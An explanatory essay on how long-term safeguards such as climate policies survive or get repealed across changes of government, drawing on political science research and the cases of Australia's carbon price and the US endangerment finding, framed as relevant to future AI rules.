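# Keeping long-term safeguards in force through changes of government, and what this means for advanced AI

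## Why a long-term policy can be undone by a single defeat

Slow-onset risks are dangers that build up slowly or arrive long after the decisions that cause them. Carbon dioxide from the coal that powered the Industrial Revolution is still warming the planet, and people who were too young to vote on public borrowing later have to help repay it. A policy against such a risk has to work for decades, so in a democracy it has to work under governments that did not choose it and may have campaigned against it. The same would be true of rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) if the worst harm is decades away.

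A legislature can repeal a long-term policy or let it expire, a ministry can delay it or cut its budget, a new government can replace it with a weaker rule, and a court can strike it down. All of these are reversals. A policy's repeal risk is the chance that it is reversed in a given year, provided it is still in force when the year begins. Its durability is how long it stays in force and keeps its effect.

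Opponents of a long-term policy can lose many times and still undo it by winning once. The political scientist Thomas Hale argues in *Long Problems* (2024) that people who win long-sighted policies must then defend them permanently, because the losers will try to reverse them and "it only takes one victory by opponents to block them". *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage.

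### When one defeat is enough

Hale's sentence is too strong as a general rule about politics, because a policy's defenders can also try again after a defeat. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, cite the campaign for universal health care in the United States, which failed in 1993, regrouped, and returned under President Obama with a different result. If restoring a law is about as easy as repealing it, and nothing irreparable happens in between, a defeat is only a setback. Hale's sentence also conflates two situations. Before a policy exists, opponents can stop it at any one stage of the legislative process, but once it is law, they have to get a bill of their own through every stage.

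A single defeat is decisive if the lapse causes irreversible harm. It is also decisive, or nearly so, if restoring the policy is much harder than repealing it. An ordinary majority may repeal a law that passed in a rare moment of public alarm, and the law may then need another such moment to return. While it is not in force, firms may also build plants that run for forty years, and the owners will fight to keep them open.

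In *The Conservation Multiplier* (2022), the economist Bård Harstad models the irreversible case. Each government in a series inherits the forest its predecessor left standing and decides what fraction to clear. A farm lobby that wants the land pays only once, because a cleared hectare stays cleared, while a donor who wants to keep the trees has to pay in every period, forever.

Suppose, for illustration, that a payment loses 5% of its value with each year of delay. An endless stream of yearly payments, starting now, then costs the donor as much as 20 payments made today. But if today's ruling party has only an even chance of holding office in any later year, and only the party in office benefits from the money, the stream is worth just 10.5 payments to that party. The donor therefore spends almost twice what the ruling party gains, whereas the decision-makers receive the full value of a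 lobby's bribe or donation.

The prospect of a future reversal also weakens protection today, because a government that thinks its successors will clear the forest anyway has less reason to spare it. Harstad calls this effect the multiplier and put it at around 2 in an illustrative calibration on two decades of Brazilian data, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Convince a Country Not to Chop Down Its Rainforest*. Brazil's record is consistent with this. Deforestation fell sharply between 2005 and 2012, and Norway paid $1.2 billion in return. Later governments tolerated rising losses, and the payments stopped in 2019 in a dispute over who controlled the funds. But this is only one country, and Harstad lists the greater influence of the pro-clearing lobby among the predictions that still need testing.

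Fear of losing office can sometimes strengthen policy instead. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) describes a model by Urpelainen (2012) in which a "green" government adopts stronger climate policy if it expects a "brown" one to replace it. The effect probably depends on how easily a successor can undo the policy. The next government can cut down a forest that this one spared, but it cannot easily reverse a power grid's switch to wind.

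### Why long problems are hard to govern

Hale calls a problem "long" when its causes and effects span more than one human generation. In an interview with Maertens (2024) in *Governing long problems*, he gave three reasons why such problems are hard to govern.

Shadow interests are the interests of people who do not exist yet. In most political fights, the people who suffer from a problem press for a solution. Many of the people who would suffer from a long-term problem are not yet born, so they depend on the living to guess what they would want and argue for it.

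The early action paradox is that a long problem calls for action before anyone feels its effects, when those effects are uncertain and few voters care. Hale's book follows a politician who tries to act early. She has to see value in an obscure cause that will bring no quick win, recruit allies who all have more urgent business, win attention for the issue despite the crises of the week, and then defeat or buy off the opposition. Opponents who fear losses next year face none of these difficulties.

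Institutional lag occurs when a problem changes but the institution built for it does not. For example, the United Nations climate convention still uses its 1992 definition of industrialised countries. The other two obstacles, shadow interests and the early action paradox, are reasons to make a good policy hard to reverse once it has passed, whereas institutional lag is a reason to keep it easy to change. Every device for protecting long-term policy has to strike some balance between these aims.

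Levin and colleagues approach the same difficulty from a different side. In 1973 Rittel and Webber had described "wicked" problems, which have no clear point at which anyone can say they are solved and leave little room for trial and error. Levin and colleagues call climate change "super wicked" because it adds four features:

- Time is running out. Supporters of health reform could wait sixteen years for another try, but the climate goes on changing while its defenders regroup.
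- The people trying to end the problem also cause it, since nearly everyone burns fossil fuel.
- No central authority controls all the choices that matter.
- Policies discount the future irrationally: governments promise cuts for a later date, and when the date comes near the cost looms large again and they postpone.

Economists have long called the last feature time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan for a future date stops looking best when the date arrives. Levin and colleagues compare it to a smoker who on Monday pays a friend to hide her cigarettes on Thursday. The comparison is helpful, but the smoker binds only herself, whereas a legislature that entrenches a climate law also binds people who voted against it and people who have yet to vote at all. The paper also defines policy that falls short of the scientific evidence as irrational, but a voter who knows the evidence and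 still prefers cheap fuel could fairly object.

Not every slow-onset risk has all four features; a national government, for instance, has full authority over its own borrowing. The shortage of time matters most for durability, because it takes away the defenders' second chance.

### What holds a policy in place

How easily a policy can be undone depends partly on how many people or institutions must agree to the change. A veto point is a stage, such as a second chamber or a court, at which someone can stop a change, and a veto player is anyone whose agreement the change requires. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) counts the players rather than the stages. Greece can change a law with a vote of its one parliament, while the United States needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President, unless two thirds of each chamber override a presidential veto. Policy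 is more stable when there are more veto players and when their views are further apart.

The distance between veto players' positions matters because a player who agrees with the others adds no further obstacle to change. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority does not obstruct it. But when François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass them through parliament as ordinary laws. A policy protected by three veto players can therefore lose nearly all of that protection in one election if a single disciplined party wins all three positions.

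Veto players protect whatever is already in place, good or bad. Tsebelis remarks that people want stability when they like the status quo and change when they don't. The same rules make a new safeguard hard to adopt and, once it is adopted, hard to remove. Levin and colleagues think that the American separation of powers helped several state climate policies survive after public interest faded. They contrast this with Canada, where power is more concentrated and the government pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in 2011.

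Policies also create supporters and opponents who influence later politics, an effect called policy feedback. In the 1930s the US government exempted prepaid hospital plans from tax. Membership of the Blue Cross plans grew from 600,000 in 1937 to about 6 million in 1940 and over 15 million in 1945. Employers, doctors and hospitals learned to work with private insurance, colleges trained people to administer it, and each of these groups then had a reason to keep it. Levin and colleagues present this as a lesson in how to make policies last. It is also a warning, because the arrangement that lasted made universal coverage harder to achieve.

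Policy feedback can create opponents as well as supporters. Sprinz and Tørstad report one study in which Spanish coal workers who received a "just transition" agreement, with money for their communities, rewarded the government at the polls. In another, Milan drivers who lost the use of their polluting cars without compensation moved towards the populist party Lega. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, warn reformers against counting on policies to build their own support, since some never take hold and others are undone by the reactions they provoke.

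Levin and colleagues want reformers to use feedback deliberately, by starting with a small policy, giving some group a reason to defend it, and widening it step by step. They distrust single sweeping laws, which tend either to fail or to shock people into resistance, and which the next government may reverse. For any proposal, they ask what would make it hard to reverse immediately, what would deepen support among the people it already covers, and what would bring in new people. They consider only the last two essential, because being hard to reverse at first just gives a policy more time.

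One of Levin and colleagues' examples was the carbon tax that British Columbia introduced in 2008. The province used the revenue to cut income taxes and shared some of it with municipalities and school boards, which would lose money if the tax were repealed. The design was sensible, and the tax outlasted several elections, but the province dropped it for consumers in April 2025. Starting small also has a more general weakness. Sprinz and Tørstad cite research finding that high-emitting firms supported the European carbon market while it was lenient and turned against it as it tightened. Support for a mild policy may not carry over to the stricter version needed to achieve its aim. Levin and colleagues concede that most processes of this kind have happened by accident and are as likely to worsen such problems as to solve them.

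### Trustee bodies, entrenchment and re-authorisation

Reformers have three main remedies for repeal risk, and governments have tried all of them.

A trustee body, such as a central bank or a court, is an institution with a long-term task and some protection from the government of the day. Hale points out in Maertens that every government that wants to borrow on capital markets has a fairly independent office to assess the future cost of its policies. He sees no reason why such offices could not do the same for climate. So far, governments have been much less willing to give up power over climate policy than over interest rates. According to Sprinz and Tørstad, even the European Union has never created an autonomous regulator for climate or the environment.

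Entrenchment makes a policy harder to reverse than to keep. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines it broadly as making political change more difficult than it otherwise would, or should, be. Formal entrenchment works through legal rules, such as a constitutional clause that only a supermajority can amend. Political entrenchment, which the paper calls "functional", works through political facts, mainly that some people would lose from repeal. The US pension programme Social Security has no legal protection against repeal. President Franklin Roosevelt designed it to create its own defenders, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

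Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that has passed strict climate rules and expects to lose power soon. It could seek a constitutional amendment or declare its statute unrepealable. It could rig election law in favour of its own voters. Or it could create tradeable emission permits, whose owners will want the market to continue, drive polluting firms abroad, or hand wide powers to a sympathetic agency. American law forbids the unrepealable statute and looks with suspicion on the rigged election rules, yet it mostly ignores the permits and the agency, though all of them serve the same end. (The last option is close to a trustee body, so the remedies overlap.)

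The democratic objection to making policies hard to reverse is that a majority in twenty years should have the same right to choose its policies as a majority today, and it will know more. Any party can also use these techniques. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature cut back the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, while exempting the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs treat this as entrenchment by labour law. Someone who supports a durable climate statute but objects to the Wisconsin law needs a reason other than durability. The likely reasons are that the climate statute protects people who cannot vote yet, or prevents harm that later voters could not repair. Constitutions entrench rights on similar grounds, and most people accept that.

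Re-authorisation, by contrast, uses a sunset clause to end a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Each new majority can then decide whether to keep the law and update whatever is out of date, which addresses both the democratic objection and Hale's institutional lag. The drawback is that the veto points that protect an ordinary law from repeal can also block a renewal, so the policy lapses if the legislature is deadlocked.

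The effectiveness of these remedies is less certain than the theory suggests. Sprinz and Tørstad reviewed 72 articles from 21 journals and concluded that researchers still understand too little about which mechanisms can bind a successor. Hale is more hopeful, but says there are "no silver bullets" and recommends combining remedies.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a policy has the same probability *p* of being repealed each year, independent of what happens in other years. The probability that it stays in force for one year is 1 − *p*, and for *T* years it is (1 − *p*)^*T*.

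| Yearly repeal risk | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35% | 97% | 90% | 84% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 8% |

A policy with a 95% chance of surviving any given year has only about a 21% chance of lasting thirty years. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk of reversal must be about 0.35%, or one reversal in roughly 285 years, and few policies in a competitive democracy are likely to be that secure.

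The risk from renewal votes compounds in the same way. A law that needs renewing every five years faces six votes in thirty years, and if it has a 95% chance of winning each one, its chance of winning all six is 0.95^6, or 74%. That is about the same as a steady repeal risk of 1% a year. For a 90% chance of winning all six, it would need a 98.3% chance of winning each one. Opponents can also try to repeal the law between renewals. If that adds a 1% risk each year, the chance of the law lasting thirty years without a break drops to 54%.

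These figures cover only the time until a policy is first repealed, but a repealed policy can return. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a policy in force is repealed, and *q* the yearly chance that a repealed policy is restored. In the long run, repeals and restorations must balance, so if the policy is in force for a share *s* of the time, then *p* × *s* equals *q* × (1 − *s*), which gives *s* = *q*/(*p* + *q*). With *p* at 5% and *q* at 10%, the policy is in force two thirds of the time, averaging twenty years in force and then ten years out. The same policy has only a 21% chance of lasting thirty years without a gap. If *q* is 1% instead, so that restoration is a fifth as likely as repeal, the policy is in force only one sixth of the time.

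Whether to judge a policy by its chance of surviving unbroken or by the share of time it is in force depends on the harm it prevents. For the rainforest, the chance of unbroken survival matters, because a single permissive government can allow the clearing of forest that ten earlier governments protected. For greenhouse gases, the share of time in force is a better guide, since each year without the policy adds roughly another year's emissions. But this measure overstates the policy's benefit if a gap leads to new coal plants or pushes the climate past some threshold. A safeguard against a single catastrophe, such as a ban on a dangerous kind of experiment, falls between these cases. A lapse makes the disaster possible but not certain, so the risk is the chance of a lapse multiplied by the chance of disaster during it, which is much lower for a gap of a month than for a gap of ten years.

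It is a simplification to treat the risk of repeal as constant and independent from year to year. The risk comes mostly after parties hostile to the policy win elections, so counting hostile governments can be more useful than counting years. If three such governments take office over three decades, and each has a one-in-four chance of repealing the policy, it has a 42% chance of surviving. Repeal risk also seems to fall as policies age, though for some policies it may rise as the profit from repeal grows.

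Uncertainty about *p* also affects a policy's estimated chance of surviving. Suppose a policy is equally likely to face no risk or a 5% risk every year. Its chance of lasting thirty years is the average of 100% and 21%, or about 61%. A policy with a known annual risk of 2.5%, the average of the two possibilities, has only a 47% chance. If the uncertain policy survives ten years, the probability that it faces no risk rises from 50% to 63%.

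## How long policies last once they are adopted

The measured risk of repeal varies widely. US state policies that narrowly won a referendum have faced an average risk of well under 1% a year, and federal agencies about 4%. An executive order can face a risk of more than 50% in the year after the other party takes the White House. Nearly all the evidence is American, and researchers have defined the end of a policy in different ways.

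### Policies that narrowly won or lost a vote

To measure the effect of adopting a policy, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened if it had lost the vote. The number of old policies still in force is weak evidence of that effect, because popular policies tend to win their votes and would probably have passed a few years later if they had lost.

A regression discontinuity design does this by focusing on close votes. Suppose measures need 50% to pass. A measure that got 50.4% and one that got 49.6% were probably about equally popular, and the gap between them may be due to the weather, or to another contest on the ballot that brought out certain voters. But only the first became law. If far more of the narrow winners than the narrow losers are in force forty years later, the likely cause is the result of the vote itself. The researcher plots the later outcome against the vote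 share, fits one curve to the losers and another to the winners, and measures the jump between the curves at the threshold. The method fails if someone can push results over the threshold, or if something else that affects the outcome also changes there.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff applied this design in 2023 to more than 800 policies that US states had put to referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* reproduces his abstract. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force by over 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. After 100 years, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, against just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many losers passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, and then these later adoptions levelled off.

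If the repeal risk were constant and no repealed policy ever returned, 80% survival over a century would imply a repeal risk of about 0.22% a year, which is lower than the 0.35% that gives a policy a 90% chance of lasting thirty years. But Freitas-Groff asked whether a policy, or some version of it, was in force at a given date, so a policy that a state repealed and later restored counts as having survived. The chance that a policy stays in force for a century without a break must therefore be lower than 80%. This matters for harms like deforestation, which a single gap can be enough to cause.

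It seems unlikely that these policies last only because they are too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. Freitas-Groff rated each measure's impact on a five-point scale and collected official projections of its fiscal effect, and neither predicted how much the vote mattered later. Leaving out obsolete policies made the vote's effect larger, because states often repeal those. The pattern was similar across policy topics and political orientations, and in smaller samples of legislation and of referendums abroad. Repeal was slightly rarer in states that require a supermajority to pass a referendum, as the theory of entrenchment predicts, but that estimate is very noisy.

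Strictly speaking, the result applies only to close votes. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) illustrates this limit with the example of school spending. Narrowly approved spending raised local house prices, but districts that vote decisively may differ from closely divided ones, so the effect there could be smaller or even negative. In a later version of his paper, Freitas-Groff used a simulation to estimate effects beyond close votes. For measures with more than 55% support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because a popular measure that fails at first is likely to pass eventually. The smaller effect therefore doesn't suggest that popular policies are easier to repeal.

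### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. A measure reaches the ballot when unusually many people care about it, and afterwards interest returns to normal. The result of the vote then stays in place, even if voters would now choose differently. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that adopting a policy created support for it.

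That last finding is in tension with the advice of Levin and colleagues, who suggest that reformers use policy feedback to make policies last. Both views can be right if feedback is powerful but uncommon, which is plausible because few ballot measures are likely to create a group with as much to lose as Social Security's pensioners. But if Freitas-Groff is right, most policies last because few people think about them, so reformers usually can't count on a new law to create its own defenders.

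Freitas-Groff's most important result for long-term safeguards is a secondary finding that policies were less likely to last if they kept attracting interest. The vote had a weaker lasting effect when a measure directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election season. Freitas-Groff does not consider the difference dramatic. Still, a carbon price or a limit on a profitable technology has opponents who would gain from repeal every year, and an industry can pay people to work on the issue long after voters have forgotten it.

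British evidence also suggests that attention can put an agency at risk of closure. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the United Kingdom's executive agencies, which carry out government work under a minister's oversight, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those getting a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them.

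Attention presumably fades after a successful repeal too, which leaves the policy's defenders to revive the issue from nothing.

### Trying again after a narrow defeat

Supporters of a defeated measure often come back quickly. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) examined 1,640 referendums on paying to preserve open land, held by 1,031 US municipalities between 1988 and 2012. They used a regression discontinuity design, and its results differed by an order of magnitude from those of a conventional comparison of all winners with all losers.

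Towns that narrowly lost held an average of 0.47 more referendums over the next five years than towns that narrowly won, and passed 0.28 more. Most of the extra referendums, about 0.3 per town, came in the first year. The figures suggest that about half the losing towns tried again because they had lost, and about a quarter succeeded, so Gill and colleagues are generous in concluding that initial defeat is "often reversed". On average, land funding in the losing towns never caught up with funding in the towns that won the first time.

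After losing, some campaigners asked for less. Among towns that voted more than once, those where the first measure failed cut the funding they proposed per resident by about 40% relative to those where it passed, although the difference was weaker among towns whose first vote had been close. Freitas-Groff saw a similar pattern in Congress, where failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. Defeat matters less when campaigners can settle for part of what they wanted, which is easier with a tax rate or a spending total than with a ban.

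Gill and colleagues followed people who wanted a new policy, so their results do not show how hard opponents work to remove an old one. The results do fit Freitas-Groff's finding that comebacks tend to happen early. Supporters of a repealed safeguard would probably do best to try to restore it within a few years, while people still remember the fight.

### Major laws, programmes and agencies

Congress rarely repeals a major law outright. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched newspapers and reference works and found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or 1.3 per two-year Congress. Congress now amends existing laws tens of thousands of times in each two-year term. The repeal count alone doesn't give a major law's yearly risk of repeal, which also depends on how many major laws were in force.

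The repeals came in bursts. Ragusa and Birkhead report in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), a summary of their research, that repeal is most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned from a long time in the minority. The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 met both conditions. In their model, a one-standard-deviation rise in the Republicans' unity would have increased the probability of repeal by 208%, given the party's long absence from power. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference, perhaps because it had already repealed what it disliked. Repeals were less likely when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart, as Tsebelis's theory of veto players predicts. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime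 laws soon after the war ended.

Even a majority that opposes a law can fail to repeal it. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, before they won control of both chambers of Congress and the White House. In 2017 they still could not repeal most of it. Ragusa and Birkhead's later book, *Congress in Reverse*, starts from this failure.

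Political conditions when a law is enacted also affect how long its original terms last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, emphasise whether one party controlled the whole government at the time and how far apart the House and Senate were. They also argue that divisive laws are more likely to be changed later, as are complex laws, because their effects are uncertain at the outset. A safeguard against a poorly understood future danger could easily be both divisive and complex.

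Federal programmes change or disappear more often than their reputation suggests. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 programmes that the federal government set up between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, they found that programmes were often cut, altered or closed, and more often when control of Congress changed parties. Closures jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that they estimated a 4 to 5% chance each year that a programme would "mutate" or end during its first ten years. At that rate, between 60% and 66% of programmes get through their first decade intact. Patashnik thinks people believe programmes last forever because they remember Social Security and forget the ones that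 vanished.

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of government agencies had a similar problem. It covered agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had closed. This left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so the sample was biased towards durable ones. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) instead traced 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 no longer existed at the end of 1997. That is 59%, which matches The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62%.

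Elections explain many of these closures. An agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office at its creation. The risk more than tripled when one party controlled both the House and the presidency at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those that rested on executive action, which is encouraging for trustee bodies with a basis in law.

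But an agency's work often continues after the agency is abolished. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining duties. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost its staff and most of its functions that year.

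### Executive orders

An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and a later president can revoke it alone. Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the orders issued since 1937, and many of those revocations were routine cleanup. A single order that President Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 earlier ones, most of which had already served their purpose. That order accounts for some 23% of all the revocations in one widely used dataset. The long-run average is therefore a poor guide to whether an order will survive if the next president's party strongly opposes it.

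In his first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's executive orders. Barack Obama rescinded nine of Bush's in 2009, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda, including Biden's main order on AI, and called for lists of others to rescind (Ballotpedia, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The Washington Times (2026) counted 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders revoked within a year, almost two thirds, but noted that two of his major statutes, on infrastructure and semiconductor manufacturing, were still intact.

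Some presidential policies go in and out of force with each change of party. Reagan barred foreign aid to organisations abroad that provide abortions, and Clinton, Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden each reversed the position he inherited. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* describes a similar cycle in the rules for federal employees' unions. Presidents can easily repeal or restore such a policy, so it may be in force about half the time.

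A president can make an order last longer by giving it an immediate physical effect. Later presidents are about 9 percentage points less likely to revoke orders that immediately release, move or assign government property or staff. Even when a later president stops a policy, its physical effects can remain. Biden paused construction of Trump's wall on the Mexican border in 2021, but miles of it stayed up.

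### From typical policies to contested safeguards

| Kind of policy | What counts as an ending | Approximate risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State policies that narrowly won a referendum, since 1900 | No version in force after 100 years | 0.2% a year |
| Federal agencies created 1946–1997 | Closed, or changed in name, location and functions | 3.8% a year |
| Federal programmes, first ten years | "Mutated" or ended | 4–5% a year |
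| Biden's executive orders, 2025 | Revoked by his successor | 64% in one year |

The first two rates are simple averages. The agency figure, for instance, divides Lewis's 251 closures by the 6,550 agency-years in his data.

The estimates differ partly because they define the end of a policy differently. A law can stay on the statute book after Congress has cut off its funding, a court has gutted it or officials have stopped enforcing it. Ragusa and Birkhead acknowledge this but count only repeals, so their total understates how often policies lose their effect. The policies Freitas-Groff counts as surviving may also include some that remain in force but no longer achieve much. The agency figures, by contrast, overstate how often policies end, because an agency's work often continues under a new name.

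Politics probably explains much of the remaining difference. For a safeguard that costs a rich industry money every year, 0.2% is almost certainly too low, because that figure comes from policies that most people forgot. The figure of about 4% for agencies and programmes seems a more sensible starting point for a contested safeguard based in statute. One that rests on an executive order may not survive the next change of party. These are judgements, and some of the evidence is against them. In Freitas-Groff's data, measures with large fiscal effects lasted as well as those with small effects, and the Affordable Care Act survived some of the most determined opposition in recent American politics.

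A safeguard is at risk mostly when a government that opposes it takes office, so one that has lasted twenty years may never have been seriously tested.

A policy's design can also bring attention back to it. With a sunset clause, opponents know years in advance when the policy will come up for renewal, so it loses some of the protection of being forgotten. Limits that tighten on a schedule have the same drawback, because each new step gives the affected firms another reason to fight.

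## Two climate policies that were repealed, in Australia and the United States

Australia put a price on greenhouse gas emissions in July 2012 and repealed it in July 2014, after one change of government. In the United States, the finding that required federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles lasted sixteen years. It survived Donald Trump's first term, but his second administration rescinded it in February 2026. Later Australian parliaments were free to legislate again, but the American repeal could prove much harder to reverse.

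### Australia's carbon price

Days before the 2010 election, the Labor prime minister Julia Gillard promised there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. She lost her majority and stayed in office with the support of the Greens and independents, who wanted a carbon price. Her Clean Energy Act 2011 charged several hundred large emitters A$23 for each tonne of greenhouse gas in the first year and A$24.15 in the second. The charge covered about 60% of national emissions but excluded farming and petrol for private cars. From July 2015, firms were to trade permits at a market price. Gillard did not object when the fixed price was called a "tax", and later said this was a mistake.

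More than half the revenue from Australia's carbon price went to households. The government raised pensions and family payments and lifted the income at which people start paying tax from A$6,000 to A$18,200. The Treasury expected the carbon price to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and the compensation to be worth A$10.10.

Policy feedback predicts that these households would defend the carbon price, but they had little to lose from repeal because Tony Abbott, who led the conservative Coalition, promised to keep most of the compensation. They could also expect lower electricity bills. A separate payment that ended with the price might have given them more reason to defend it. However, Canada ended its federal carbon charge in 2025 even though the charge came with a quarterly rebate.

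The carbon price also did not create a group of investors who would lose from repeal. The Act declared permits to be personal property, which opponents saw as an attempt to make repeal expensive. But firms could not save fixed-price permits for later years, and the repeal came a year before the trading market was due to open, so nobody had built up a valuable stock of permits.

Abbott had become party leader in 2009 by a single vote, in a revolt against his predecessor's support for emissions trading. His slogan was "axe the tax". Electricity bills had been rising for years, largely because of spending on the grid, and the carbon price added about 10%. Abbott's former chief of staff, Peta Credlin, said in 2017 that the carbon price had not really been a carbon tax, and that the label had turned an environmental argument into one about household budgets. By the September 2013 election, Labor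 itself was promising to "terminate" the tax by starting the trading scheme a year early.

Abbott argued that the carbon price raised the cost of living and destroyed jobs without helping the environment. His government estimated that repeal would save the average household A$550 a year. The Treasury's modelling gave the environmental argument some support, because it projected that domestic emissions would still rise until 2020, with firms buying foreign credits to make up the difference. Abbott also had a democratic argument, since he had won an election that he called a referendum on the carbon tax.

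### How the repeal passed the Senate

The new government had won the lower house, but the repeal also had to pass the Senate. Most Australian senators serve fixed six-year terms, and those elected in September 2013 did not take their seats until July 2014. Labor and the Greens therefore still controlled the Senate in March 2014, when they voted the repeal down.

In the new Senate, the Coalition had 33 of the 76 seats and needed 39 votes to pass the repeal. Labor and the Greens had 35, which left eight senators who were independents or from small parties. Three of them belonged to the party of Clive Palmer, a mining magnate whose nickel refinery was liable for the carbon price. Without those three, the Coalition could get at most 38 votes. Palmer's senators blocked the bill on 10 July in a dispute over how to make power companies pass the savings on to customers. A week later, the repeal passed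 by 39 votes to 32.

The Senate delayed the repeal by less than a year. It was a veto point, but the protection it gave depended on who held the seats, as Tsebelis's theory predicts.

### What happened to emissions

The fullest early estimate of the carbon price's effect covers electricity. In *Impact of the carbon price on Australia's electricity demand, supply and emissions*, O'Gorman and Jotzo (2014) estimated that the price cut emissions from the main eastern grid by 11 to 17 million tonnes over two years, or 1% to 1.5% of Australia's total emissions in that time. People used a little less power, and generators shifted away from the dirtiest coal.

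The grid's emissions rose by a few per cent in the year after repeal. This before-and-after comparison exaggerates the effect of the price. Hydroelectric companies had run down their dams while the price made their power more valuable, so they had less water left afterwards. Demand for grid electricity had also been falling before the price began, as factories closed and households installed solar panels.

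O'Gorman and Jotzo thought that the carbon price had probably done little to change investment in power stations, because investors doubted it would last. The threat of repeal therefore weakened the policy before it was repealed, as in Harstad's model of deforestation. It also made the policy easier to attack, because the policy was achieving less.

### The agencies that survived

The Coalition also wanted to abolish three bodies that Labor had created alongside the price. All three still exist.

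The Clean Energy Finance Corporation lends to clean energy projects. Its founding Act gave it A$2 billion a year for five years, so a hostile government could not cut off its funding through the annual budget. Closing it would also have cost the government money, because its loans earned more than the government paid to borrow. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency gives grants for research and early projects. The Climate Change Authority advises on targets, and its designers modelled it on the committee set up under the UK's Climate Change Act.

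Each body had its own statute, so the government needed the Senate to pass a separate repeal for each. Palmer announced in June 2014 that his senators would vote to repeal the price but keep the finance corporation and the Authority. The bill to abolish the renewable energy agency also stalled in the Senate. By contrast, the Climate Commission, which explained climate science to the public, had no statute, and the new government closed it the day after taking office. This fits Lewis's finding that a basis in statute protects American agencies.

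Luck mattered too, because the statutes would probably not have saved any of the bodies if Palmer's party had won no seats and the Coalition had won three more.

Some of the surviving bodies were weakened. The Climate Change Authority shrank to a handful of staff, and several members resigned. In 2016 the two main parties agreed to cut A$500 million from the renewable energy agency's funding. But because the bodies still existed when Labor returned to office in 2022, the new government could use them immediately. It gave the Authority a formal role in advising on targets and raised the finance corporation's capital from A$10 billion to about A$30 billion.

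### How far the Safeguard Mechanism replaced the price

The Coalition replaced the carbon price with a fund that paid firms to cut emissions. In 2016 it added the Safeguard Mechanism, which set a limit, called a baseline, for each facility emitting more than 100,000 tonnes a year. The baselines were so high that they constrained few firms.

Labor amended this scheme in 2023 instead of proposing a new carbon price. Baselines now fall by 4.9% a year until 2030, and a facility that exceeds its baseline must buy credits to cover the excess. The Coalition had created the scheme, which probably made it harder for the party to repeat its old campaign. But by then Australia had gone nine years without a serious limit on industrial emissions.

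The reformed scheme restores only part of the carbon price. It covers a little under a third of national emissions, half the share the old scheme covered, and a facility pays only for emissions above its baseline. A plant that emits a million tonnes, with a baseline that started at the same level, must cover 49,000 tonnes in the first year, which would cost A$1.7 million at A$35 a credit. Under the old scheme, the same plant would have paid A$23 million if it had no free permits. But the most exposed exporters received free permits for up to 94.5% of their industry's average emissions, so an average plant of that size in such an industry would have paid about A$1.3 million.

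For those exporters, the replacement is about as strict as the original, and it tightens every year. But in practice the scheme charges nothing to power stations, Australia's largest source of emissions, and it raises no revenue to compensate households.

### The US endangerment finding

The American case depends on section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act. It requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in his judgement, contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This judgement is called an endangerment finding, and once the EPA has made one, the agency must set standards.

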